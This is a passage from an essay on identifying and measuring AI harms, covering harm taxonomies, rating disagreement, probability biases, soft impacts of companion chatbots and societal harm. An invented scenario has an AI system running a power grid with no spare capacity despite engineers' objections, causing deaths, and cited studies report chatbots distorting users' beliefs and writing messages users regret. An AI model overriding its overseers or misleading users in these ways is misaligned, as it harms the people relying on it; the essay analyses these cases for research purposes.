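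The assisted teams became less anxious about companion chatbots and more willing to recommend one to a friend. One member no longer saw the risks as "unmanageable or insurmountable", although the chatbot had not changed. This could be an improvement in judgement if the earlier anxiety was groundless, but it could also be a mistake, since a team that has found a remedy for every risk on its list may forget that the list is incomplete. Govers and colleagues noticed that the risks people came up with themselves were more often long-term and social, while those the assistant suggested mostly concerned faults in the model. Such a tool could plausibly help a team describe bad advice to a suicidal user but do little to help it describe a slow change in how people make friends.

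Descriptions of real events should be safer than invented ones. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built software that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded incidents and picks out the most relevant. For a digital wallet, it chose an incident in which users of Character AI, a chatbot service, could read each other's private conversations. The two products have little in common, but a similar leak would also hurt the wallet's users. In a trial, 21 people planned how to assess a product's risks, looked at such incidents and revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all eleven scales, including concreteness and rigour. The trial had no control group, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and people who have just spent an hour or more on a plan may well think it has improved.

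A better test would be to keep the lists until the products had been on sale for a few years, then check which of the harms had occurred. None of these experimenters did that. They have good evidence that people can learn to describe more harms, but hardly any that people learn to describe the harms that later occur.

### What evaluators measure

Once someone has described a harm, an engineer can try to measure it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) drew on 257 computing papers to collect 791 measures of how well AI systems live up to ethical principles. They sorted the measures by the five categories of harm in the taxonomy that Shelby had helped devise.

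| Category of harm | Share of measures | Example of what researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 29.2% | How often users follow the system's suggestions |
| Social system | 25.9% | How much electricity the system uses |
| Allocative | 25.0% | How loan approvals differ between groups |
| Representational | 13.1% | How strongly a model links groups with stereotypes |
| Quality of service | 6.7% | How accuracy differs between groups |

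The coverage is much patchier than these shares suggest. All the measures of harm to the social system covered either people's understanding of AI or AI's use of resources, and none covered culture, politics or the economy. If chatbots were weakening friendship across society, none of these measures would detect it.

About 17 percent of the measures rely on people's perceptions, such as whether a user feels in control. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to say what harm such answers indicate. The widower might truthfully report that his chatbot makes him feel better while losing touch with his neighbours. But an evaluator who ignored his answer would discard the best evidence of what his evenings are like.

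Many of the measures describe a system at a single point in time, and none of the papers discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use during training and deployment. Measuring once suits a harm that happens on a particular day, such as an unfair loan refusal, but it can miss dependence on a chatbot, which may take years to develop. Rismani and colleagues also found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component, such as a model or a training dataset, to a harm that users later experienced. For example, researchers count how many of a model's sentences contain offensive language, but the count doesn't measure how those sentences affected readers. The database search covered papers up to August 2023, so it misses most research on the chatbots that people use now.

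Whether people measure a harm also depends on whether they can fix it. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models. All of them had rejected publicly available tests, often because the tests didn't fit their product or didn't measure what they were meant to. One found that many examples in a set meant to detect gender bias merely contained words to do with gender. Some also put off measuring a harm if they could see no clear way to reduce it, though 12 interviews are too few to show how common this is. Putting off such measurements is a reasonable use of limited time, but it could leave a company with many precise figures on offensive words, which it knows how to filter, and no record of loneliness.

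### How far people disagree about harm

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful), to find out where people's judgements of harm diverge. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and one about how to traffic children the top. A language model had written each request at eleven levels of harm, and the researchers chose mostly borderline versions.

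The raters disagreed most about requests that were moderately to fairly harmful. One was a request for what the academic literature records about how people injure themselves, which could come from a nurse or from somebody in danger. Because Li and colleagues selected for borderline cases, we can't use their figures to estimate how often people disagree about ordinary requests. The figures do show that the disagreement isn't all due to carelessness. For instance, people who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits, compared with about 27 percent for the content of the requests.

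Requests connected with immediate and tangible dangers, such as crime or harm to children, received higher ratings than those connected with psychological or social harm. This may be good judgement, since a broken arm is worse than many kinds of distress. The ratings may also differ because people can picture a broken arm more easily. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers never described the same harm both concretely and abstractly. Either way, a panel of ordinary people would probably rank most of the harms critics fear from companion chatbots low.

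Experts' worries don't follow severity closely either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 types of risk. One type, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, ranked eighth when each expert picked the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth for severity, which experts rated only for risks in their own field. The experts may have picked whatever came to mind most easily, or they may have cared about something that the severity scale didn't measure.

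### One victim and many

Campaigners often assume that people care more about one named victim than about thousands of unnamed ones, a tendency psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. If the effect is strong, an ethicist who introduces a practice through one person's story biases readers' judgement of it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and Callousness*, a 2007 paper by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. They paid people five dollars to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans. In the first experiment, Rokia's readers gave $2.83 on average, and the readers of statistics gave $1.17. When the researchers explained the effect to people beforehand, donations for Rokia fell to $1.36, while donations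 from readers of the statistics stayed low, at $1.26.

It isn't obvious which of the original groups was making the mistake. Perhaps people who read Rokia's story gave too much, or perhaps those who read the statistics gave too little to help millions of hungry people. If the statistics group gave too little, the concrete description partly corrected the mistake. People who knew about the effect became more consistent, but only by giving less to Rokia, which few moralists would call an improvement.

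Later research suggests that the effect is small. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between the type of appeal and people's willingness to help, which means the type of appeal accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in willingness. The effect was clearer when the appeal used a photograph of a single child living in poverty.

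Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed those studies and found signs that researchers had published successful experiments more readily than failed ones. They then repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about a thousand people and found no effect. The participants only said how much they would give, which is easy to do for any recipient, so an effect on real donations may still exist.

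The evidence that naming a victim distorts readers' sympathy is therefore weaker than commonly thought. Knowing Simon Pilbrow's name probably didn't make readers much more indignant about his lost Child Benefit. A name may still influence which stories editors print, but none of these experiments measured that.

### Detailed stories and probability

There is better evidence that detail distorts estimates of probability. In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a conference on forecasting in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because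 the suspension happens whenever both events happen. *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports average estimates of 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them made the mistake openly. But the invasion gave a reason for the suspension, and a story is easier to believe when it explains why something happens.

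Stories about AI invite the same mistake. Suppose that an analyst fears a deadly power cut at some time in the next ten years, and explains how it could happen:

1. A power company lets an AI system more capable than its engineers run a regional grid.
2. To save money, the system runs the grid with almost no spare capacity.
3. The engineers object, but they have forgotten how to run the grid without it.
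4. A cold spell overloads the grid, and more than a hundred people die.

Let the first step have a probability of 0.5. Let the second have a probability of 0.4 if the first has happened, the third 0.3 if the first two have happened, and the fourth 0.2 if all the others have. (These figures are invented.) The probability of the whole story is their product:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012

None of the steps sounds absurd, yet the story has only about one chance in 83 of coming true. Even if every step had a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole story would be only 0.41. Adding a detail, such as the month of the cold spell, would make the story more vivid but could not make it more probable.

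An analyst has to estimate each probability after the first on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Engineers are much more likely to forget how to run a grid if a machine has been running it for them, so multiplying each step's standalone probability would give an answer that is far too low.

Such a power cut could also happen in ways the story doesn't describe. If there were nine other stories, each as probable as this one, and at most one of the ten could come true, the probability of a deadly power cut would be 0.12. This is why refuting one story about an AI catastrophe leaves much of the dispute unresolved.

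Another kind of concreteness, counting cases, makes the fallacy less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a health survey of adult men. When they asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent did. It seems easier to see that one group fits inside another when we imagine people we could count. An analyst could picture 1,000 regions with grids like the one in the story. The company hands over control in 500 of them, the spare capacity disappears in 200 of those, the engineers can't step in in 60 of those 200, and people die in 12 of those 60.

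Listing more examples can also change an estimate. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. The students gave natural causes a probability of 58 percent. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent, although they covered the same deaths. This increase, called the unpacking effect, brought the estimate closer to the true figure of about 92 percent. For unnatural causes, naming accidents and homicides raised the estimate from 32 to 53 percent, further from the true figure of about 8 percent.

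In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that people gave disease a lower probability as a cause of death when the question listed unusual examples, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, followed by "any other disease", than when it listed none. A sceptic who illustrates the danger of AI with a far-fetched case can therefore make the whole category seem less likely, even though it still includes every other case.

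Lists also look more complete than they are. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems". The researchers removed several major causes from another group's diagram, which should have raised that share to about 47 percent, but this group put it at 14 percent. The workshop teams who felt calmer after listing the risks of a companion chatbot may also have underestimated the risks missing from their lists.

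### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics of AI companies suspect a different distortion, that dramatic talk of human extinction draws attention away from more mundane harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of present problems or a benefit, and then said how much various risks concerned them.

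In a questionnaire, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, though this may not hold outside a questionnaire.

Respondents to a questionnaire, though, can call every risk serious without having to choose between them. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon can't hear evidence on both extinction and welfare fraud software, and a newspaper editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. Critics who fear distraction may be right about committees and newspapers, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't study. Their participants also read only a few headlines on one occasion, which is very different from years of news coverage. Still, the experiment was large, and anyone who claims that members of the public forget about bias when they hear about extinction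 now needs evidence to counter it.

The headlines raised readers' concern about catastrophe, although a headline alone gave them little reason to think that one had become more likely. Vivid accounts of present harms call for caution too, since they can presumably raise concern without giving readers much reason for it.

### Uses of a detailed claim

The story about the power cut is less probable than the bare claim that AI will cause a deadly power cut, because it contains more details that could be wrong. Those details also make it more useful to a safety inspector, who can look up how much spare capacity the grid has and ask the engineers when they last ran it by hand. If they did so last month, she can rule out that story and move on to the next. In Michigan, anyone who pointed out the averaged pay gave auditors something to look for in the files. The claim that the system was unjust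 was also true, but auditors couldn't have used it to decide which records to check.

Judging how likely a harm is requires evidence beyond a concrete description, such as how often similar things have happened. Its importance depends on how many people it affects and how much they lose. Suppose a reporter writes about a man who left his choir because he preferred to spend Thursday evenings with a chatbot. Her article would give researchers a good reason to find out whether regular users drop out of choirs and clubs more often than similar people do. But the article alone would not be evidence that many of them do, or that a man leaving his choir matters more than someone being falsely accused of fraud.

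## What if people disagree that an effect is bad, or have no word for it?

If researchers found that regular chatbot users drop out of choirs more often than other people, some readers would consider it a harm and others would see it as just a change of hobby. In *Identifying the Normative Challenges Posed by Technology's 'Soft' Impacts*, the philosopher Swierstra (2015) explains why institutions tend not to address such effects and suggests how people could judge them anyway.

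### Hard and soft impacts

On Swierstra's account, governments made the dangers of technology manageable partly by narrowing down which ones they would deal with. An impact had to meet three conditions:

- Assessors can put numbers on it, such as the chance of an accident and the amount of damage.
- Nearly everyone agrees that it is harmful, because it damages something like safety, health or the environment.
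- The technology causes it directly, and not through the choices of the people who use it.

Impacts that meet all three conditions are hard, and the rest are soft. When a boiler explodes in a family's kitchen, an engineer can estimate how often that model fails, nobody wants to be scalded, and the family did nothing to cause the explosion. A court can make the manufacturer pay, which gives other manufacturers a reason to build safer boilers. Swierstra thinks this system has worked well for the dangers it covers.

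People worried about soft impacts long before there were any such assessors. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories and give the masses knowledge meant only for their rulers. Nobody could measure the lost wisdom, keen readers would deny losing any, and each reader decides how far to rely on books. Much the same is true of the fear that Facebook makes friendship shallower. Swierstra calls these "orphan impacts" because no company or official has to answer for them.

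Many impacts meet only some of the conditions. An ecologist might calculate how far a genetically modified plant will spread, while her neighbours disagree about whether that matters. Most people would agree that playing violent computer games all day is harmful, but they would disagree about whether to blame the game or the player.

Which impacts count as hard also changes over time. People once took seriously the objection that a food was "unnatural" and paid little attention to whether its production was sustainable. Today officials do ask about sustainability, and few of them care whether a food is unnatural. Swierstra thinks policymakers and companies decide which impacts count as hard largely to suit themselves, based on what they are willing to answer for. A chatbot company might, for example, publish figures on how its product handles messages about suicide, but treat any effects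 on users' friendships as the users' own business.

The line may be sensible even if it suits the people who drew it. Swierstra traces it partly to Europe's religious wars, after which liberal states learned to keep the peace by leaving questions about the good life to individuals. Few of us would want the government to judge our friendships. But Swierstra argues that some individual choices end up affecting everyone else. People took up the internet one at a time, but it changed work, study and courtship so much that hardly anyone can now avoid it. Similarly, if most of a teenager's classmates take their troubles to a chatbot, she will have fewer people to confide in, even if she never uses one herself.

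### The contraceptive pill

In an earlier paper, *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (2013), Swierstra recalls that when the contraceptive pill reached the Netherlands, religious authorities warned that it would make women licentious. In the 1950s, fear of pregnancy and public shame helped keep unmarried women chaste, and the pill removed much of that fear. Women did break away from the old sexual morality, and from the idea that men should rule over them. The authorities were right about what would happen, but most people now call it emancipation rather than decay.

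Swierstra calls this technomoral change. He holds that technology provokes it without causing it, since people still have to work out how to respond. They usually follow their moral routines without thinking. A new device creates situations that the routines don't fit, so people start arguing about what they had taken for granted. They may settle on a new routine, or the argument may never end. They may even return to the old routine with a better understanding of it. For instance, someone could say that chastity became a real virtue only after the pill, because until then it had been hard to distinguish from fear of pregnancy.

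This makes it difficult to say whether the pill did harm. A Dutch clergyman of the 1950s and his granddaughter could agree on every statistic about sex and marriage, and he could still consider the pill a disaster while she considered it a success. She might not hold her standards if the pill had never existed, so using them to judge it could bias the verdict in its favor. His standards weren't independent of technology either, because they developed in a world without reliable contraception.

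According to Swierstra, Kant thought moral change was impossible, because otherwise people could be condemned today for doing what was their duty yesterday. Part of this problem disappears if we separate what people believe is right from what is right. Astronomers changed their minds about how the planets move without any change in the planets' motion, and the Dutch may likewise have changed their minds about women without any change in how women ought to be treated. A history of people's standards doesn't show which of them were correct, or that all of them were equally good.

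### Between relativism and fixed foundations

Swierstra warns against two easy ways of choosing between the clergyman and his granddaughter. Moral presentism always favours today's standards, which rules out learning anything from the future. Moral futurism always favours later standards, and so assumes that people never lose a moral insight. He also rejects the search for principles so basic that they never change, because he thinks it makes people less curious and less willing to learn.

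Swierstra instead recommends comparing present standards with imagined future ones and using each to question the other. He likens this to raising a teenager or living beside neighbours. A parent keeps negotiating rather than making one final decision, notices what has stopped working and sometimes changes her own mind. He calls this "coping".

The pill is a fair test of this advice. The granddaughter can explain that her grandfather's standards appealed to him because an unplanned pregnancy could ruin a woman's life, and that the pill greatly weakened this reason. She can also point out that he excused men for what he condemned in women. He would find it harder to explain away her view, though he could still say that her generation had forgotten what sexual restraint was for. The exchange gives us some reason to side with her, but Swierstra offers no rule for deciding when one side has won.

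He also relies on fixed principles more than he admits. He treats openness, curiosity and willingness to learn as indispensable, and describes people's vulnerability and capacity to flourish as the most basic part of morality. These principles are very general, but they provide a way to criticise a change that everybody has come to like. His 2013 paper mentions the old fear that technology would turn people into slaves whose contentment made them less likely to rebel. If a change leaves people unable to imagine or try any other way of living, their contentment is weak evidence that the change was good.

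The pill does well by this standard, because a woman who prefers chastity can still choose it. Companion chatbots might do worse. If people came to see ordinary human impatience as a defect, some might lose too much practice at putting up with it to find out whether doing so was worthwhile. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but researchers could look for signs of it by checking whether heavy users who give up their chatbots can rebuild their friendships.

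Coping also works best when both sides can adjust. A parent and a teenager have to live with each other, whereas a chatbot company can alter its product overnight and may earn more the longer people use it. Sometimes people have to say yes or no, like a head teacher who must decide by September whether to allow companion chatbots on the school's tablets. Swierstra's approach would favour a decision she can reverse, perhaps a trial for one year group with a review at Easter, but she couldn't use it to decide what to conclude from the review.

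### Two studies of chatbot use

Researchers can turn some worries about companion chatbots into hard impacts, or something close to them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment in which 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages to a chatbot. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the AI company OpenAI, varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

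Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have had longer conversations. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more attractive as company, also tended to be more dependent on it, but again it's unclear which caused which.

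Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so it could compare versions but couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one. Failing to detect an effect in four weeks also doesn't rule out a small effect or one that takes years to appear. Still, the experiment was large, and its result is evidence against the claim that an engaging voice quickly makes people lonely.

The experiment treats "chatbots isolate people" as a claim about loneliness scores, which evidence can contradict. It leaves out people who never use a chatbot but whose friends do, and any change in what people expect of friendship. Loneliness is roughly the gap between the company someone has and the company she wants, so a woman who stops wanting visitors may score as less lonely while seeing nobody. Her score could fall because the chatbot helped her or because it changed her standards, and we can't tell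 which from the questionnaire alone.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how relying on a chatbot might disempower people, which is even harder to measure. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't truly her own, or acts against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

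They applied this definition to 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model discarded those with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's deepest values, the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. For value judgements, this potential is rated mild if a user occasionally asks for the chatbot's opinion, moderate if he asks it whether he is a good person, and severe if he trusts nobody else's moral guidance.

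| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against his or her own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a value judgement not truly his or her own | None found |

Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. In one recurring pattern, users had the chatbot write their romantic messages word for word and advise them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent such a message and later told the chatbot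 "it wasn't me".

These figures are rough. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time, but this is loose agreement on a four-level scale, where "moderate" counts as close to both "mild" and "severe". Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message later and never told Claude. They also studied a general assistant, and the rates could be quite different for a product sold as a friend.

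Their definition judges each user by his own values, so it avoids the dispute about what friendship is for. The widower who confides in a chatbot every evening would probably count as attached to it, but they treat attachment as something that may make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. If he knows what he is talking to and lives as he wants to, they would record no harm. This respects his judgement, but their method can't detect a loss he doesn't recognise. Technomoral change makes this problem worse, because somebody whose values have shifted over several years of such conversations may act fully in line with the new ones and regret nothing.

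### Carmita Wood and the missing word

People may also fail to report a wrong because they have no concept for it. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job in Cornell University's nuclear physics department after persistent, unwanted sexual advances. Willis's article on coercive control quotes the journalist Susan Brownmiller's account of Wood's application for unemployment benefit. A claims investigator asked Wood why she had left after eight years, and she was at a loss to describe what had happened.

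Wood later spoke to Lin Farley, who ran a seminar at Cornell where women had compared their experiences at work and found that many had similar stories. The group coined the term "sexual harassment". According to *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023), they needed a name for a speak-out, a public meeting where women would describe what men had done to them.

The British philosopher Miranda Fricker used Wood's case in 2007 to explain what she calls hermeneutical injustice. This is the disadvantage of people who can't make sense of an important part of their experience because the shared language lacks a concept for it. Fricker attributes the gap to unequal power rather than bad luck. Men had much more influence than women over the language of law and work, and had little need of a word for what Wood had suffered.

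Some of Fricker's critics think she makes women like Wood sound more confused than they were. Wood understood enough to leave her job. Other critics add that women of colour had already been resisting harassment at work, and that Fricker overlooks what they understood about it. On this view, the people who lacked the concept were mainly officials and employers. This matters because an investigator who thinks a woman can't understand her own experience may explain it to her when he should be listening.

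Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2025), divide the process into three steps that can fail separately. Somebody has to form the concept, as the women at Cornell did. The rest of society has to take it up, and may refuse if the people who formed it have little power. Then individuals have to apply it to their own lives. In their example, Aimee in the television series *Sex Education* has heard of sexual assault but doesn't at first see that a man on a bus has assaulted her. All three steps depend on what Milano and Prunkl call epistemic infrastructure, which includes any place where people can compare experiences, such as Farley's seminar or an online forum.

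Milano and Prunkl argue that algorithmic profiling weakens this infrastructure. Profiling uses personal data to infer facts about someone automatically, for example to choose which advertisements she sees. Two people in the same seminar each know what the other has heard, but when they browse the web separately, they don't know what is on each other's screens. A woman who sees only advertisements for badly paid jobs may conclude that there are no better ones. They call this isolation "epistemic fragmentation".

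Unlike Wood, the woman in the job advertisement example doesn't need a new concept, because "discrimination" is already a familiar word. She needs to know which advertisements men see. A 2015 experiment that Milano and Prunkl cite made this kind of comparison by changing the gender in Google's advertising settings, and found that users set to "female" saw fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. Milano and Prunkl's argument is strongest where isolation also prevents people from forming a concept, but examples of that are hard to give, because an author who can describe the wrong clearly already has most of the concept. Milano and Prunkl acknowledge that the internet has also made it much easier for many isolated people to find each other.

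### Why reports of harm don't come in

Wood's interview shows one way a regulator can miss a product's harms even after asking people about them. If a form asks why someone left her job and offers no suitable category, she may write "personal reasons", and the official will count her among the people who left for personal reasons.

A better question can sometimes solve the problem. An interviewer who asked "Did your boss touch you after you told him to stop?" could have learned a lot from Wood before anyone had coined the term "sexual harassment". But the interviewer would have needed some idea of what to ask about, which could have come only from listening to women like Wood first.

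Plain questions don't help if people can't know what has happened to them. According to Milano and Prunkl, a US healthcare algorithm that was in the news in 2019 used the money spent on a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so it rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. Patients couldn't have reported this fault because they didn't know that software was assessing them. Even if a patient had known, the hospital might have refused to show her the record, or she might not have understood it. She would also have learned little from her own record, because the fault appeared only in comparison with other people's.

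People may also like chatbot responses that mislead them. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, probably because the signs of this often included regret. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn about a user who regretted sending a text message, but it might count a user as satisfied if he had come to believe, falsely, that his colleagues were spying on him.

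These findings show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of a lack of harm, but they don't prove that users' judgement is worthless. People who rate conversations are unusual, and they rate the whole conversation, so a man may be praising the chatbot's patience rather than its theory about his colleagues. Many of the conversations were also only potentially misleading.

Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so users can't easily notice that thousands of others are receiving the same kind of scripted message. Anthropic's researchers could, because the company holds the transcripts. It is odd for a company to be the organisation best placed to discover what is wrong with its own product. A consumer group could reduce that advantage by inviting volunteers to meet and compare their transcripts, much as Farley's students compared their jobs.

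### Stories about changed practices

Because soft impacts are vague, Swierstra suggests describing them in stories. A hard impact is typically an event, such as an explosion, whereas a soft impact is a change in a practice, such as nursing or raising children. A story can show several people adapting to a device in different ways. It can be a short scene from a possible future or a longer scenario that shows how people got there.

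Friends might start using chatbots to apologize to each other. Tom forgets Anna's fortieth birthday and asks a chatbot to write her an apology. The message is warm and tactful, but Anna suspects that he didn't write it, so she has her own chatbot accept the apology. After a few years of this, nobody in their circle values written apologies much, and people who are really sorry apologize in person.

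Tom's friends write less sincerely but visit more, and the story leaves open whether this is a loss. It does reveal an unstated norm that most people follow, that apologizing should take some effort. When Swierstra asks students to write down the norms they follow in his class, they list rules such as arriving on time and switching off their phones. They notice these because people keep breaking them, and overlook countless others that nobody breaks. A story about an imagined technology can reveal some of these overlooked norms by showing them being broken.

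A story of this kind needs a test, especially since added detail makes a story feel more probable while making it less so. Swierstra says that critics can check a scenario against what is technically feasible, what society wants, how people have adapted to technology before and what psychologists know. It is safest to check one link at a time:

1. Chatbots can write a tactful apology, and people already ask them for personal messages. Sharma and colleagues found many such requests.
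2. Some people send what the chatbot wrote. Sharma and colleagues found examples of this too, including some in which the sender regretted it at once.
3. People value an apology less if they suspect that a chatbot wrote it. Psychologists could test this by showing the same message to two groups and telling only one of them where it came from.
4. Whole circles of friends stop trusting written apologies. This is a guess, although a historian might find out whether anything similar happened when shops began to sell printed greeting cards.

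The beginning of the story is therefore well supported, but the end is speculative. Anyone who uses it in an argument about chatbots should say where the evidence stops, and should try to write a rival story from the same starting point, perhaps one in which Tom is shy and a chatbot helps him make the first apology of his life. If both stories pass the same checks equally well, the evidence doesn't yet favour either, and the next step is to find out which kind of user is more common.

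Technologists sometimes dismiss such scenarios as fantasy. Swierstra replies that technologists tell stories too, because they attract money and support by promising a future in which their technology has succeeded. A company that promises to end loneliness is describing a changed practice, and critics can check each step of its story in the same way.

### Testing a new word

The other remedy is to create the missing concept. The term "sexual harassment" allowed women to recognise that what had happened to one of them in a laboratory had also happened to another in a shop. Lawyers could then define it and employers could prohibit it. But a new word may also spread without helping anyone, so a useful test is whether people can check which cases it applies to.

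"Sexual harassment" passes this test. Two strangers who hear that a manager kept touching an employee after she told him to stop will agree that it counts, even though people argue about borderline cases such as a clumsy compliment. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues mention another writer's phrase, "the death of our humanity", for a future in which people merely carry out AI's judgements. Two observers of the same city could hardly agree on whether this had happened there, though the phrase may express a serious fear.

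"Situational disempowerment" falls somewhere in between. Sharma and colleagues published their criteria and the instructions they gave to the models, so other researchers can check whether they get similar results with other chatbots. The concept is also clear enough for us to recognise mistakes. The model was supposed to flag users who treat a chatbot as their master, but it also flagged conversations in which users ordered the chatbot to call *them* master, which clearly don't fit the definition. The weak part is the idea of a value judgement that isn't truly one's own. Someone reading a transcript can check whether a man asked the chatbot if he should leave his wife, but not whether the conclusion he reached was really his.

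"Epistemic fragmentation" is easier to check. An investigator can ask whether any of the people who saw a set of job advertisements could find out what the others saw, and if any could, the term doesn't apply.

A word can pass the test and still contain a bad moral judgement. The clergyman of the 1950s could have applied "promiscuous" consistently to the young women of his parish, and a neighbour could have checked his list, but people would still have had to ask what was wrong with the women's behaviour. With sexual harassment, we can answer that question without using the term: a man uses his power over a woman's wages to press her for sex that she doesn't want. Some of the wrongs that chatbots do can be described just as plainly, such as encouraging a frightened man to believe that his family is plotting against him. Nobody has yet described what the widower may have lost as plainly, in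 words that he would accept as a description of his own evenings.

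## What if there is no identifiable victim or event?

An interviewer could ask the widower about his evenings. But for some effects that people attribute to AI, there is nobody in particular to ask, because each person loses very little or the loss seems to belong to a whole country.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Smuha starts from Feinberg's definition of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and asks whose interest is set back. Suppose police use face recognition software that makes more mistakes with dark-skinned people.

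- A Black man whom officers stop because of a false match suffers individual harm.
- Everyone whom the software treats this way suffers collective harm, which is the sum of their individual harms. They may be complete strangers to each other.
- Society suffers a harm too, because everyone has an interest in living in a country that treats its citizens equally. That includes white people and people whom the cameras never film.

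Smuha gives two more examples of societal harm. A campaign that uses personal data to manipulate voters wrongs the people it targets, but the election result affects everyone else too. If officials approve an AI system's decisions without being able to assess them, they weaken the rule of law even for people who never claim a benefit or appear in court.

She holds that societal harm goes "over and above the sum of individual interests", which is open to doubt. A man who never enters a courtroom still relies on honest courts whenever he signs a lease, so we could describe damage to the courts as a small loss to each of several million people. Either way, no single person has lost enough to complain about.

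The lack of an identifiable victim matters in Europe, where the law deals with harm from AI mostly by letting individuals complain. Smuha gives several reasons why they don't. People may not know that a system has harmed them, or may be unable to prove it. Even if they know, a lawsuit may cost far more than they lost. They may also have agreed to the practice because they like the service, but they can't consent for the other people it affects. For example, a company can use what it learns from one customer to target another who never shared similar information.

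Societal harm also appears slowly, and usually comes from a practice that many organisations repeat rather than from one act. Several firms may have built parts of the same software, several employees may have had a say in its use, and several agencies may use it, so each can blame the others.

*Collective Societal Risks*, from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes much the same gap. EU rules mostly apply when somebody breaks the law or clearly harms an individual. But a lawful system that ranks products or recommends videos can slowly change what a whole population buys and watches. The board wants officials to make better use of existing laws. Smuha would add new powers modelled on environmental law, which lets people demand information about pollution or comment on a planned factory without proving that they will be harmed. She would like agencies to publish assessments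 of their AI systems for public comment, and an independent body to monitor the effects on society. She concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but thinks monitors could break it down into parts they can check.

### The Harmless Torturers

If societal harm is a sum of tiny losses, somebody has to explain how they add up. The best-known attempt is in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, with each victim attached to a machine with a switch. One turn of the switch increases the pain by too little for the victim to notice, but a thousand turns cause agony. At first, each torturer turns his own victim's switch a thousand times.

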